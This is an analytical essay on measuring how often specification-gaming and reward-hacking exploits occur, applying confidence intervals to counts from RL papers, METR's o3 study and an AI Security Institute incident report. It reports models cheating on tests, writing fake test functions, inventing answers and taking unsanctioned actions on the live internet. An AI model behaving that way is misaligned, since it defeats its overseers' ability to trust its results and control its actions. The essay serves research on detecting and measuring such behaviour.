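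In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents from people's judgements about which of two short clips looked better. They use "run" in the usual sense. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained networks to play Atari games by mutating them and averaging the best. They call games played by a finished network "evaluation runs", but these are rollouts.

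| Paper | Separate training runs | Numbers that are easy to mistake for runs |
|---|---|---|
| Popov and colleagues | 10 for each condition | 16 workers sharing one network; 1,000 test starts |
| Christiano and colleagues | 3 per curve on Atari games and 5 in simulated robotics, but 1 where people gave the feedback | 16 parallel workers; 3 reward predictors inside each agent |
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues | 3 for each setting | 798 mutated networks at each step; 30 evaluation runs |

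One paper on the Atari game Q\*bert includes counts of both training runs and rollouts. Chrabaszcz and colleagues made 3 training runs per setting, and after the longer training time, which they label 5 hours, the three networks had mean scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. They also report that the network that found a bug worth nearly a million points could not always use it, and scored low in 22 of 30 rollouts. That network therefore exploited the bug in 8 of 30 rollouts, while probably 1 in 3 training runs found it. They don't identify the run, but there is good reason to infer that it was the one with the top score. If 8 rollouts shared one high score and 22 shared one low score, that run's published mean and standard deviation would put the high score at about 975,000, which fits the reported value of the bug. The researchers tried six parent-population sizes (the number of top networks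 averaged at each step) with 3 runs each, so the denominator could be 3 for the setting in the table or 18 for the whole sweep. Using 18 would also require checking the scores of the other 15 runs for the bug.

### Exploits from before the published runs

The well-documented run count for the Lego flip covers other runs, not those that produced the flip. Popov and colleagues rewarded the arm in stages, with 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. Their program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they describe as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". Earlier, while designing the reward, they had measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and an agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

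The paper mentions the flipped brick in one sentence, along with two other failures from the same period. The arm also learned to grip the brick in a way that made it unsuitable for stacking, and to hold on to the brick without ever stacking it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. The 10 agents behind each published curve were trained with the finished reward functions, so they come from different runs. The paper also reports that stacking succeeded from 95.5 percent of 1,000 random starting positions. The roughly 45 failures are rollouts by trained policies and don't show how often the arm learned to flip the brick.

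The bicycle entry may be a similar case. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) sets two tasks, first balancing a bicycle and then balancing it while riding to a goal. The learning curve for balancing averages 40 agents, which is unusually many. But according to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent rode in circles because it earned reward for approaching the goal and lost none for moving away. Balancing alone has no goal to approach, so the 40 agents can't be the denominator for the circling. The relevant count is the number of runs on the second task, and in particular the number with no penalty for moving away from the goal.

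In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber describe an agent that learned to dodge fireballs inside a simulation that was itself a trained neural network. They report discovering "in our initial experiments" that the agent could stop monsters from shooting, and they use the same phrase in a later version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). If they changed the set-up after those experiments, any total they give for later ones would cover different runs.

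A run count for this exploit also has two levels, because both the simulation and the agent are trained. Training 20 agents in one simulation would show only how exploitable that simulation is, and if it happened to have a large flaw, all 20 might find it. Measuring how often the whole method goes wrong would require training several simulations, such as 20 with one agent in each.

### Pong and the robot hand

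*Specification Gaming Examples* credits two exploits to Christiano and colleagues, but only the one in Pong is in their paper. Their method trains a neural network, called the reward predictor, on the clip comparisons, and trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward. The researchers normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one experiment they collected them all at the start, so the predictor never learned about situations the agent reached later. On Pong this "sometimes" produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and kept up extremely long volleys.

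Each Atari curve for this set of experiments averages 3 runs. If "sometimes" refers to those 3, the exploit appeared in 1 or 2 of them. But the researchers may also have meant runs they didn't plot, so the safest outcome to record is "denominator only".

The list's entry describes a predictor "being fooled by bouncing the ball back and forth" but omits that the comparisons had stopped. The paper has other Pong runs in which comparisons continued, and agents in those runs matched or came close to agents trained on the real score. Adding those runs to the 3 in the denominator would make the exploit look rarer, because they already had the remedy in place. No human judge was fooled in this experiment, since the comparisons came from a program that used the game's score.

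OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the research, describes a robot hand that fooled its evaluators by hovering between an object and the camera so that it seemed to grasp the object. The post introduces this as an example of what can happen "in some domains" and gives no number of runs. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

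Krakovna and colleagues credit their clip of the robot hand to "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". The paper gives clear run counts for eight simulated robotics tasks, including hopping, swimming and balancing a pendulum, but none of them involves grasping. Its counts, 5 runs per curve or a single run where people gave the feedback, therefore can't be used for the hand.

There is no paper on the boat race. OpenAI's 2016 post describes what happened "when we trained an RL agent" and gives one average score, without explaining whether the average covers several races by one agent or several agents. According to the post, CoastRunners belonged to an internal benchmark for comparing reinforcement-learning systems on racing games, so OpenAI may well have old results from other agents on the same game, if anyone kept them.

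### How average scores hide an exploit

Three training runs of Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, could average 7 in several ways. All three agents might have won by 7 points. Two might have won every point while the third lost every point. Or one might have won 21–0 while the other two exploited the game by learning to keep the ball in play forever, scoring 0. A table of averages would be identical in all three cases, though only the last includes the exploit.

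Whether individual scores reveal an exploit depends on how many points it earns compared with honest play. The Q\*bert bug earned far more points than anything else in the game, so it stands out when the runs are listed separately. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues had published only the average of their three runs, readers would have seen about 95,000, a score that no run came near. The median alone, 16,673, would have shown no sign of the bug.

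The treasure-room entry probably resembles Q\*bert in this respect. It concerns Go-Explore, a 2019 system by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues that played Montezuma's Revenge. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a specific sequence of actions let the agent stay in the treasure room indefinitely and collect unlimited points, when the game should have moved it to the next level. A run that used this trick in its final games would score as much as the time limit allowed. A reader would therefore look in the paper first for a list of scores by run, then for any rule that excluded the bug from those scores.

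By contrast, an agent trained by Marin Toromanoff and colleagues in 2019 exploited the game Elevator Action for only "a small amount of reward", according to the entry, by staying on the first floor and killing the first enemy over and over. In a table, its score would look like that of an agent that hadn't learned much. Because the score wouldn't be an outlier, the only reliable way to find the exploit is to watch each trained agent play.

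An exploit is even harder to spot when it earns the same reward as success. In the wall-sensor task, from a 2019 paper by Tom Le Paine and colleagues, an agent called R2D3 was supposed to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on the wall. It found that pressing an object against the sensor in a precise way kept the sensor active afterwards. The reward presumably depended on the sensor, so each run that ended this way would count as a success in the results. The quoted passage describes this as "the strategy learned by R2D3", which suggests that the bug was still present in the published runs and that the trick was typical of them. If so, the paper's total number of runs is a valid denominator, and the number of runs recorded as successes may be close to the numerator. Somebody would still have to confirm that none of the agents in those runs stacked the blocks.

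A large spread in scores is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the agent found an exploit. In the table by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the best network on Breakout averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158, a wider spread relative to the mean than many exploits would produce. The spread seems to come from legitimate play. In the best solution they describe, the agent opened a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, as good players do, but lost quickly from some starting positions.

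A small spread in scores doesn't rule out an exploit either, because a Q\*bert network that reliably lured its enemy off the platform for extra lives could score very consistently. The paper doesn't link this behaviour to a particular run, and no score in the table is unusual enough to identify one.

Training time also affects what a table can show. After the shorter training time, labelled 1 hour, the highest mean score among the same three Q\*bert runs was 8,000. If the researchers had stopped there, the table would not have shown the million-point bug.

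### Three faulty reward models and one reversed sign

Three of the list's entries come from a 2018 paper by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with a reward learned from human preferences and demonstrations. In Hero, the learned reward favoured shots that narrowly missed a spider. In Private Eye, it favoured actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but didn't. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent received it too early for what looked like grabbing a key. Runs have to be counted separately for each game. The quoted captions all begin "The agent has learned to exploit a fault in the reward model", and each links to a video. This is consistent with one agent per game but doesn't rule out more.

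What the paper's totals mean depends on whether people were still correcting the reward model while the agent trained, and on whether several agents trained against the same reward model. The Pong experiment shows how much the first can matter. If agents shared a reward model, they all faced the same fault, so their runs are no more independent in this respect than runs of agents trained in one copy of Ha and Schmidhuber's simulation.

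In a 2019 paper by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, a text generator produced obscenities because two reversed signs in the code made training push it towards them. The model didn't have to find a loophole by chance, so almost any run with that code would have moved in the same direction, and a frequency of 1 in 1 would be true but uninformative. It would be more useful to know how often such coding mistakes get into training runs, but one anecdote can't show that. The denominator for the exploit itself is the number of runs made before somebody corrected the code, which presumably excludes the runs behind the paper's main results.

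### Entries without a paper

Four entries lead to a tweet, a video, a forum comment and a bug report. None of these formats requires a run count, so the most direct way to recover one is to ask the author. Asking sometimes works, as Dharna and colleagues found while compiling their collection. The question should be narrow enough to answer from memory. "How many times did you train it from scratch, and how many of those ended like this?" is better than asking whether the behaviour was common.

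Someone using the name Custard Smingleigh tweeted about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards, and the list's compilers found the tweet through a Tumblr blog. The author writes about a single robot at home, and training a physical machine takes a lot of free time, so the number of runs is probably small and may be one. The entry includes no code. If the author has forgotten the number, it can't be recovered, though anyone with a similar machine could try the same reward.

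Jesús Higueras's ceiling video shows a creature that was supposed to cling to the ceiling but instead used a bug in the physics engine to shoot out of bounds. The entry lists him as both the author and the person who passed the example on, so in 2015 or later he apparently knew that somebody was collecting such stories. He may still have the program.

The hardest of the four to repeat would be the image classifier that guessed labels from file locations, which a user named Ierymenko described on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The trick relies on differences in how long the drive takes to reach each file, which depend on the drive and the order in which somebody saved the images. On a modern solid-state drive, where location makes far less difference, evolution might find nothing to exploit, and a count of zero would then be due to the new drive.

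The bug report is more promising. A user named Chopra reported in 2018 that a robot arm, trained to slide a block to a target position on a table, had moved the table instead. The entry names the simulated task, FetchPush-v0 from OpenAI's Gym software, and the training method, hindsight experience replay. This method lets an agent learn from failed attempts by treating wherever the block ended up as the goal. People write bug reports so that others can reproduce a fault, and users who have seen the same thing often reply underneath. Such replies would report more runs with the exploit, but they wouldn't show the total number of runs, because users whose arm pushed the block properly have no reason to comment.

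### What a rerun measures

When no record survives, someone can train the system again, and in some cases this costs little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run took about a day and cost around $25 in computing. In the Pong experiment a program supplied the comparisons, so nobody would have to pay human judges. A hundred new runs would cost about $2,500 at 2017 prices and would give a percentage in place of "sometimes". Repeating the Q\*bert experiment would take more computing, although Chrabaszcz and colleagues published their code. Each of their runs used 400 processors for 10 hours, so a hundred would take 400,000 processor-hours.

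Some systems are too expensive to retrain just to see how often a behaviour recurs. Dharna and colleagues reprint an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the corner sequences that human players use, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Few people could afford to repeat the training enough times to learn how often a new run would drop the same sequences.

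As with the food-and-poison experiment, a rerun would measure a reconstruction, which can differ widely from the original. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted to compare their method with one from OpenAI, but found no public code for Atari games and rewrote it with OpenAI's help. They judged that their results roughly matched the published ones. On Q\*bert, however, OpenAI had reported 147.5 points after an hour of training, while three runs of the rewritten code averaged 8,275, 1,400 and 1,250. If an ordinary score can differ by a factor of eight or more after a careful reconstruction, the rate of a rare exploit could easily differ too.

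A rerun can estimate the original rate only if it uses the same simulator or game, learning code, settings and training time, and above all the same mistake. Rerunning the table-moving arm experiment requires the version of FetchPush-v0 from before anybody acted on the bug report. Rerunning the Lego arm experiment requires the faulty reward function, but Popov and colleagues describe the fault only as a "wrong reference point on the brick", so somebody rebuilding it would have to guess which point. Rerunning the boat race requires the game, OpenAI's Universe software and a learning algorithm that OpenAI doesn't name in its post.

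Only the seed should change between runs, so that the runs form a sample. Repeating the original seed with identical versions would, at best, reproduce the run that is already known.

If someone trained 100 boats in a similar lagoon and 60 of them circled, that rate would apply only to the new boats, and it would be a mistake to write it beside the 2016 anecdote.

### Results for the reinforcement-learning sources and the entries without papers

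In this table, "open" has the same meaning as in the one for the evolutionary papers.

| Exploit or surprise | Runs reported | Runs that showed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle circling (Randløv and Alstrøm) | 40 for balancing; open for riding to a goal | Open | Open; the 40 are different runs |
| Boat circling in a lagoon (OpenAI, 2016) | Not reported | Not reported | Neither |
| Robot hand in front of the camera (OpenAI, 2017) | Not reported | Not reported | Neither |
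| Endless volleys in Pong (Christiano and colleagues) | 3 | "Sometimes" | Denominator only |
| Flipped Lego brick (Popov and colleagues) | 10 per condition, all with the finished reward | Not reported | A count for different runs |
| Monsters that never shoot (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) | Open | Open | Open; any count probably for different runs |
| Million-point bug in Q\*bert (Chrabaszcz and colleagues) | 3, or 18 with the sweep | Probably 1 of the 3, inferred from scores | Denominator only; numerator by inference |
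| Faulty reward models in three games (Ibarz and colleagues, 2018) | Open | Open | Open; separate counts needed for each game |
| Endless stay in the treasure room (Ecoffet and colleagues, 2019) | Open | Open | Open; scores by run may reveal it |
| First enemy in Elevator Action (Toromanoff and colleagues, 2019) | Open | Open | Open; scores unlikely to reveal it |
| Tricked wall sensor (Le Paine and colleagues, 2019) | Open | Open | Open; both numbers possible |
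| Reversed reward sign (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) | Open | Open | Open; any count probably for different runs |
| Vacuum cleaner driving backwards (tweet, 2018) | Not reported | Not reported | Neither, unless the author remembers |
| Creature leaving through the ceiling (video, 2015) | Open | Open | Open; the author may have the program |
| Labels guessed from the hard drive (forum comment, 2013) | Open | Open | Open; a matching rerun is unlikely |
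| Arm that moved the table (bug report, 2018) | Open | Open | Open; a rerun needs the unrepaired version |

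## Stating how often an exploit occurred

The search through the original papers found both the number of runs with the exploit and the total number of runs for two surprises from digital evolution and, with some inference, for the million-point bug in Q\*bert. These counts are small, which a percentage alone would hide. "A third of runs" could mean 1 run in 3 or 100 in 300, and the first is far weaker evidence. Readers need both counts and the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced them.

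### Intervals for small counts

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 uses. The textbook method extends the range by an equal margin above and below the observed rate, which works badly for small counts. If an exploit occurred in 1 run out of 3, this method gives a range from −20 to 87 percent, even though a rate can't be negative.

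The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. If x of n runs showed the exploit, p = x/n and z = 1.96, the two ends of his interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 1 run in 3, p + z²/2n is 0.3333 + 0.6403 = 0.9736. The square root is 0.4252, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.8334. The divisor is 2.2805. The lower end of the interval is (0.9736 − 0.8334) ÷ 2.2805, or about 6 percent, and the upper end is (0.9736 + 0.8334) ÷ 2.2805, or about 79 percent.

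| Case | Count | Unit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert bug, published setting | 1 of 3 (inferred) | Training runs | 6% to 79% |
| Q\*bert bug, all six settings | 1 of 18 (if no other run found it) | Training runs | 1% to 26% |
| Q\*bert bug, one trained network | 8 of 30 | Rollouts | 14% to 44% |
| Step counter | 1 of 50 | Evolved populations | 0.4% to 10% |
| EQU, all nine functions rewarded | 23 of 50 | Evolved populations | 33% to 60% |

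The 8 of 30 rollouts come from one network that Chrabaszcz and colleagues had already trained. Another 1,000 test games would narrow the interval for that network to a few percentage points, but would not narrow the interval for training. Using 18 runs instead of 3 does narrow that one, but it also changes what is measured, because the 18 runs come from six versions of the algorithm. The result is an average over those versions, some of which might never find the bug.

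Wilson's formula assumes that the runs are independent, that they share one underlying rate, and that the count is correct. If the researchers overlooked the exploit in some runs, the true rate may lie well outside the interval.

### When no run shows the exploit

If none of n runs shows the exploit, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of n runs without the exploit is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

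In the Avida experiment that rewarded only EQU, none of the 50 populations evolved it, so the rate under those conditions could be as high as 6 percent. Wilson's formula gives an upper limit of 7 percent because it allows a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side instead of 5 percent on one.

The 3/n shortcut overstates the upper limit when there are very few runs. For the imaginary laboratory that saw five clean runs after repairing its simulated floor, the shortcut would give a limit of 60 percent and the exact formula 45 percent. Both are far above the old rate of 10 percent, and the laboratory would need 29 clean runs to bring the exact limit below that rate.

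Runs without an exploit are evidence that it is rare only if the system was capable of it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests a training method designed to prevent reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. Its pilot runs with a learned approval signal showed no hacking, but they lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study. The paper warns that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack". Applying the rule of three to such runs would give a misleadingly reassuring upper limit on the rate of hacking, because the agents had not learned enough to hack.

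### Why an anecdote says so little about the rate

If a share p of runs produces an exploit, the chance of seeing it at least once in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A laboratory that makes 50 runs at a rate of 2 percent has a 64 percent chance of seeing it. A laboratory that makes 1,000 runs at a rate of 0.1 percent has a 63 percent chance. Both would report the same anecdote, although the first exploit is 20 times as common as the second. If an exploit occurred, its rate is unlikely to be far below 1/N, but a reader who doesn't know N can't use that to estimate the rate.

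Collecting more anecdotes doesn't show how often an exploit occurs, because their number also depends on how many people could have encountered one. Take two imaginary research fields in which every project makes 20 runs and half of the researchers who see an exploit report it. The first field has 200 projects, each with a loophole that 5 percent of runs exploit, so the expected number of anecdotes is 200 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) × ½, or about 64. The second has 6,400 projects, each with a loophole that only 0.1 percent of runs exploit, so the expected number is 6,400 × (1 − 0.999²⁰) × ½, or about 63. A curator could expect almost the same number of anecdotes from both fields, although the exploit rates differ by a factor of 50.

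Curators then select again. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and a "greatest hits" collection favours the strangest exploits. If those are also rarer, the collection will lean towards rare exploits. But common exploits are more likely to turn up in somebody's runs and be reported, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Adding run counts to the entries would not remove this problem entirely. Suppose many laboratories each make 3 runs of systems with a true exploit rate of 5 percent. About 86 percent of the laboratories see no exploit and submit nothing. The rest report a rate of at least 1 in 3, and their average is 35 percent, seven times the true rate. If each laboratory made 50 runs, the average among those that saw an exploit would be 5.4 percent. So the interval of 6 to 79 percent for Q\*bert is probably too high, because the experiment is on the list only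 because the bug appeared. A fair estimate would also include similar experiments in which nobody found a bug.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty with side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers, but warns that nobody can calculate the incidence of a side effect from them. Many cases go unreported, publicity can increase reporting, and the database doesn't include patients who took the drug without trouble. Regulators use the reports to decide what to investigate, then look for rates in trials and health records, where they can count everyone who took the drug. Researchers can likewise use the two collections of anecdotes to decide which exploits to count.

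### Rates for models that are already trained

Several recent studies of language models do report counts. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model on programming and AI research tasks from two suites, RE-Bench and HCAST. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted a run as reward hacking if the model tried to cheat, whether or not it succeeded. The table adds Wilson intervals to METR's published counts.

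| Task or suite | Runs with reward hacking | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry (RE-Bench) | 21 of 21 | 100% | 85% to 100% |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest (RE-Bench) | 12 of 28 | 43% | 27% to 61% |
| Optimize a Kernel (RE-Bench) | 6 of 24 | 25% | 12% to 45% |
| All of RE-Bench | 39 of 128 | 30% | 23% to 39% |
| Number List Steganography (HCAST) | 6 of 18 | 33% | 16% to 56% |
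| File Recovery (HCAST) | 2 of 6 | 33% | 10% to 70% |
| All of HCAST | 8 of 1,087 | 0.7% | 0.4% to 1.4% |

Counts let readers check how much the rate varies between tasks. All 39 cases in RE-Bench come from three tasks, and the suite's other 55 runs have none. In HCAST, two groups of tasks account for all 8 cases, and the remaining 1,063 runs have none. HCAST's overall rate of 0.7 percent therefore describes hardly any actual task, because the rate was about a third in those two groups and apparently close to zero elsewhere. Pooling the two suites would give 47 cases in 1,215 runs, or 3.9 percent, but that figure depends on how many runs METR did of each suite.

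METR wrote that reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. Dividing the rounded percentages gives that ratio, but dividing the counts gives a more accurate one of about 41.

METR's search methods also affect the comparison. On RE-Bench, its researchers looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run of the three tasks where those scores came from cheating. This turned up many more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so didn't show up as high scores. On HCAST, where many tasks are scored only as pass or fail, they used another language model to flag suspicious runs and reviewed those by hand. Part of the gap between the suites could therefore come from less thorough searching on HCAST.

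METR compared the two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The high-score method found 3 cases and the monitoring model found 4, but 2 of these were the same, so together they found 5. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate animal populations. If the methods were independent, the same calculation would give a likely total of 3 × 4 ÷ 2, or 6 cases. With such small numbers this is only a rough guide, but METR concluded that its counts might be serious underestimates.

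Even within one task, the reported rate of an exploit depends on what counts as a run. In a further experiment on Optimize LLM Foundry, METR gave o3 five versions of the prompt, 20 times each, and recorded whether its first response described a plan to cheat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reprints the results. With the original prompt, o3 described such a plan in 80 percent of attempts, while the main table shows cheating in 100 percent of complete runs. The two figures don't conflict, because a model that starts honestly can still cheat later.

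The rate fell from 80 percent (16 of 20 attempts, with an interval of 58 to 92 percent) to 70 percent (14 of 20, 48 to 85 percent) when the prompt added "Please do not reward hack". It rose to 95 percent (19 of 20, 76 to 99 percent) when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended. The experiment supports METR's conclusion that such instructions didn't stop most of the cheating, but it is too small to show that any of them increased it.

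METR also compares the model with people, who had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks. It knows of only one case in which a person cheated the way the models did. But it doesn't give the number of human attempts alongside that case, so readers can't compare the human rate with the 0.7 percent.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues test more models and report Wilson intervals for their rates. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. In the empty-file task, telling models to skip anything impossible cut the rate below 3 percent for all except Grok 4, which still invented an answer 7 percent of the time.

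The sample sizes mean different things in different settings. In the sales setting, a model has to record the day's confirmed sales and can reach its quota only by recording an invalid one. Each result comes from 100 repeats of the same prompt. The two programming settings each use 80 different problems, and every problem includes one incorrect test. If half the attempts show the exploit, the intervals are nearly the same width, 40 to 60 percent for the 100 repeats and 39 to 61 percent for the 80 problems. But the repeats measure only how a model responds to one prompt, while the 80 problems also capture variation between problems.

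In two other settings, the exploit can't be identified from a single run. In one, a customer-service model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measure how much more often it omits the link for rude customers than for friendly ones, and they record a negative difference as zero. This is a sensible way to detect favouritism, but it pushes the estimate up slightly. A model that omits the link equally often for everyone will sometimes appear to favour friendly customers by chance, and chance results in the other direction can't cancel these out because they are recorded as zero.

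A report of a relative increase should include the underlying rates. After reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the exploit rate rose by an average of 43 percent in the non-coding settings and 301 percent in the coding ones. A 301 percent increase could take a rate from 1 to about 4 percent or from 20 to about 80 percent, and the difference would matter to someone using the model.

The chess study by Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), which Summerfield and colleagues discuss, counts each game as one run. A reader also needs the number of games to put a confidence interval on o3's rate of 74 percent. The interval would be 60 to 84 percent if the count were 37 of 50 games, and 70 to 78 percent if it were 370 of 500.

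### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Incident reports can also give the number of runs. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that some models under test had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, which involved seven models. Dividing 19 by 122 gives about 0.16 actions per run, which a reader could easily misread as 16 percent of runs. The true share is about 8 percent.

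| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | Share of runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% (11% to 35%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% (0.5% to 15%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% (up to about 7%) |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8% (5% to 14%) |

The count of 9 affected runs for Mythos 5 comes from subtracting the one GPT-5.6 Sol run from the published total of 10. The overall 8 percent averages seven models in whatever proportions AISI happened to test them, so it is a poor guide to the rate for any one model. The upper limit of 7 percent for the other five models applies to them as a group. Each had only about nine runs on average, so the limit for any one of them would be much higher.

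These intervals are probably too narrow, because runs that influence one another provide less information than the same number of independent runs. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used messages that an earlier agent had left in public.

### Counting training runs

The studies of o3 and other finished models can't show how often training produces a model that cheats. METR's 1,215 runs, for example, all come from one trained model. The older anecdotes about evolved creatures and game-playing agents are mostly about what training produced, so the closest modern equivalents are studies that repeat the training.

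Even a study of training may report its main result in a unit other than training runs. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems and penalised attempts to cheat. Strong penalties cut the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent. These are shares of solutions, so they don't show how many training runs ended in hacking.

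A count of training runs should also list the runs that broke down separately. If 7 of 10 runs ended in hacking, 2 broke down and 1 ended without hacking, the interval for 7 of 10 is 40 to 89 percent. If the runs that broke down had no real chance of ending in hacking, they should be left out of the denominator, and the interval for 7 of 8 is 53 to 98 percent. A reader who has all three counts can calculate either interval.

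*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that in all five seeds, training increased the share of the model's answers that an automatic checker accepted and reduced the share that were correct. On average, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56 to 98 percent. Five out of five gives an interval of 57 to 100 percent for the rate of this outcome. However, each run used only 320 sampled responses, and more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before this training began. The count therefore measures how reliably training strengthened an existing behavior, not how often a model without that behavior would acquire it.

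*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) has the largest set of repeated runs. The researchers trained language models of two sizes on programming problems 325 times, under 33 combinations of settings. In most runs, the prompt said that a function called run\_tests would evaluate the solution but did not show the function. A model could therefore write its own version that made any solution pass. The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks, and recorded when it occurred.

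Their results show why test runs of a model can't substitute for training runs. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner, and one that rarely hacked at first could discover the trick and amplify it quickly. Prompt order and learning rate also changed the timing, and taking more samples per prompt could bring the onset forward. Deng and colleagues attribute the last effect to the greater chance of finding a rare hack at least once, which is the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ applied within a single training run.

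Deng and colleagues also measured how unreliable a small number of runs can be. They made 10 runs for each of eight combinations of settings, split each ten at random into two groups of five, and used the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other. Over 100 such splits, the average error was 24 percent. It was 45 percent for the version that left the prompts most prone to hacking until last. Because the two groups differed only by chance, two experimenters with five runs each could easily have reported noticeably different onsets.

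These onset times can't be converted directly into a count of runs that ended in hacking, because the researchers assigned the final training step to any run that never reached the onset. The count can be guessed for one combination, which used a lower learning rate. Its prediction error was zero for both the median and the earlier onsets, which would be very unlikely if the runs had reached the onset at different steps. Most likely, all or nearly all of the 10 runs finished without reaching it. Even if none of the 10 runs ended in hacking, the true rate for that combination could be as high as 26 percent.

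Computing time helps to explain why such studies stop at 5 or 10 runs. The larger model in *SimHack* has 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but one training run still took about 49 hours of processor time on a specialised chip. Fifty runs, the number in the two Avida papers, would take about 2,450 hours. Ten runs can separate an exploit that nearly always appears from one that rarely does, but if an exploit appears in 5 of the 10, the confidence interval for its rate is 24 to 76 percent.

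Some results still come from single runs. Most of the pilot results in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* come from one seed each, and the paper describes the lack of averages over several seeds, with confidence intervals, as an important gap. It also notes that its software can produce different results from the same seed. Recording the seed is good practice, but it doesn't guarantee that someone else can reproduce the run.

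### A template for an entry

Six fields would cover most of what an auditor needs. The table fills them in for the million-point Q\*bert bug, using what Chrabaszcz and colleagues published.

| Field | What to write | Q\*bert bug |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What counts as one run | One network trained from random starting weights |
| Runs made | Runs in which the exploit was possible | 3 at the published setting; 18 across all six settings |
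| Runs with the exploit | A count, marked if inferred | Probably 1 of the 3, inferred from scores; unknown for the other 15 |
| Exploratory or final | Whether these are the runs behind the published results | Final |
| How detected | Who or what looked for the exploit, and in which runs | The researchers watched trained agents play; unknown whether they watched every run |
| What was changed afterwards | Any repair, and which runs came after it | Unknown |

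The last field prevents an auditor from using a later set of repaired runs as the denominator for an early exploit, an easy mistake to make with the food-and-poison experiment. The detection field matters most when the count is low or zero, because METR's comparison suggests that even a deliberate search misses cases.

Unlike an empty cell, "unknown" should mean that somebody checked the source and did not find the answer, so the next auditor doesn't have to repeat the search. For the boat in CoastRunners, the unit would be one training run, the number of runs with the exploit would be at least 1, and the other four fields would be "unknown".

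If a source also reports rollouts, they should go in a separate row with their own unit. The Q\*bert description could then end with one more sentence: "Probably 1 of 3 training runs found the bug (95% interval 6% to 79%), and the network from that run used it in 8 of 30 test games."
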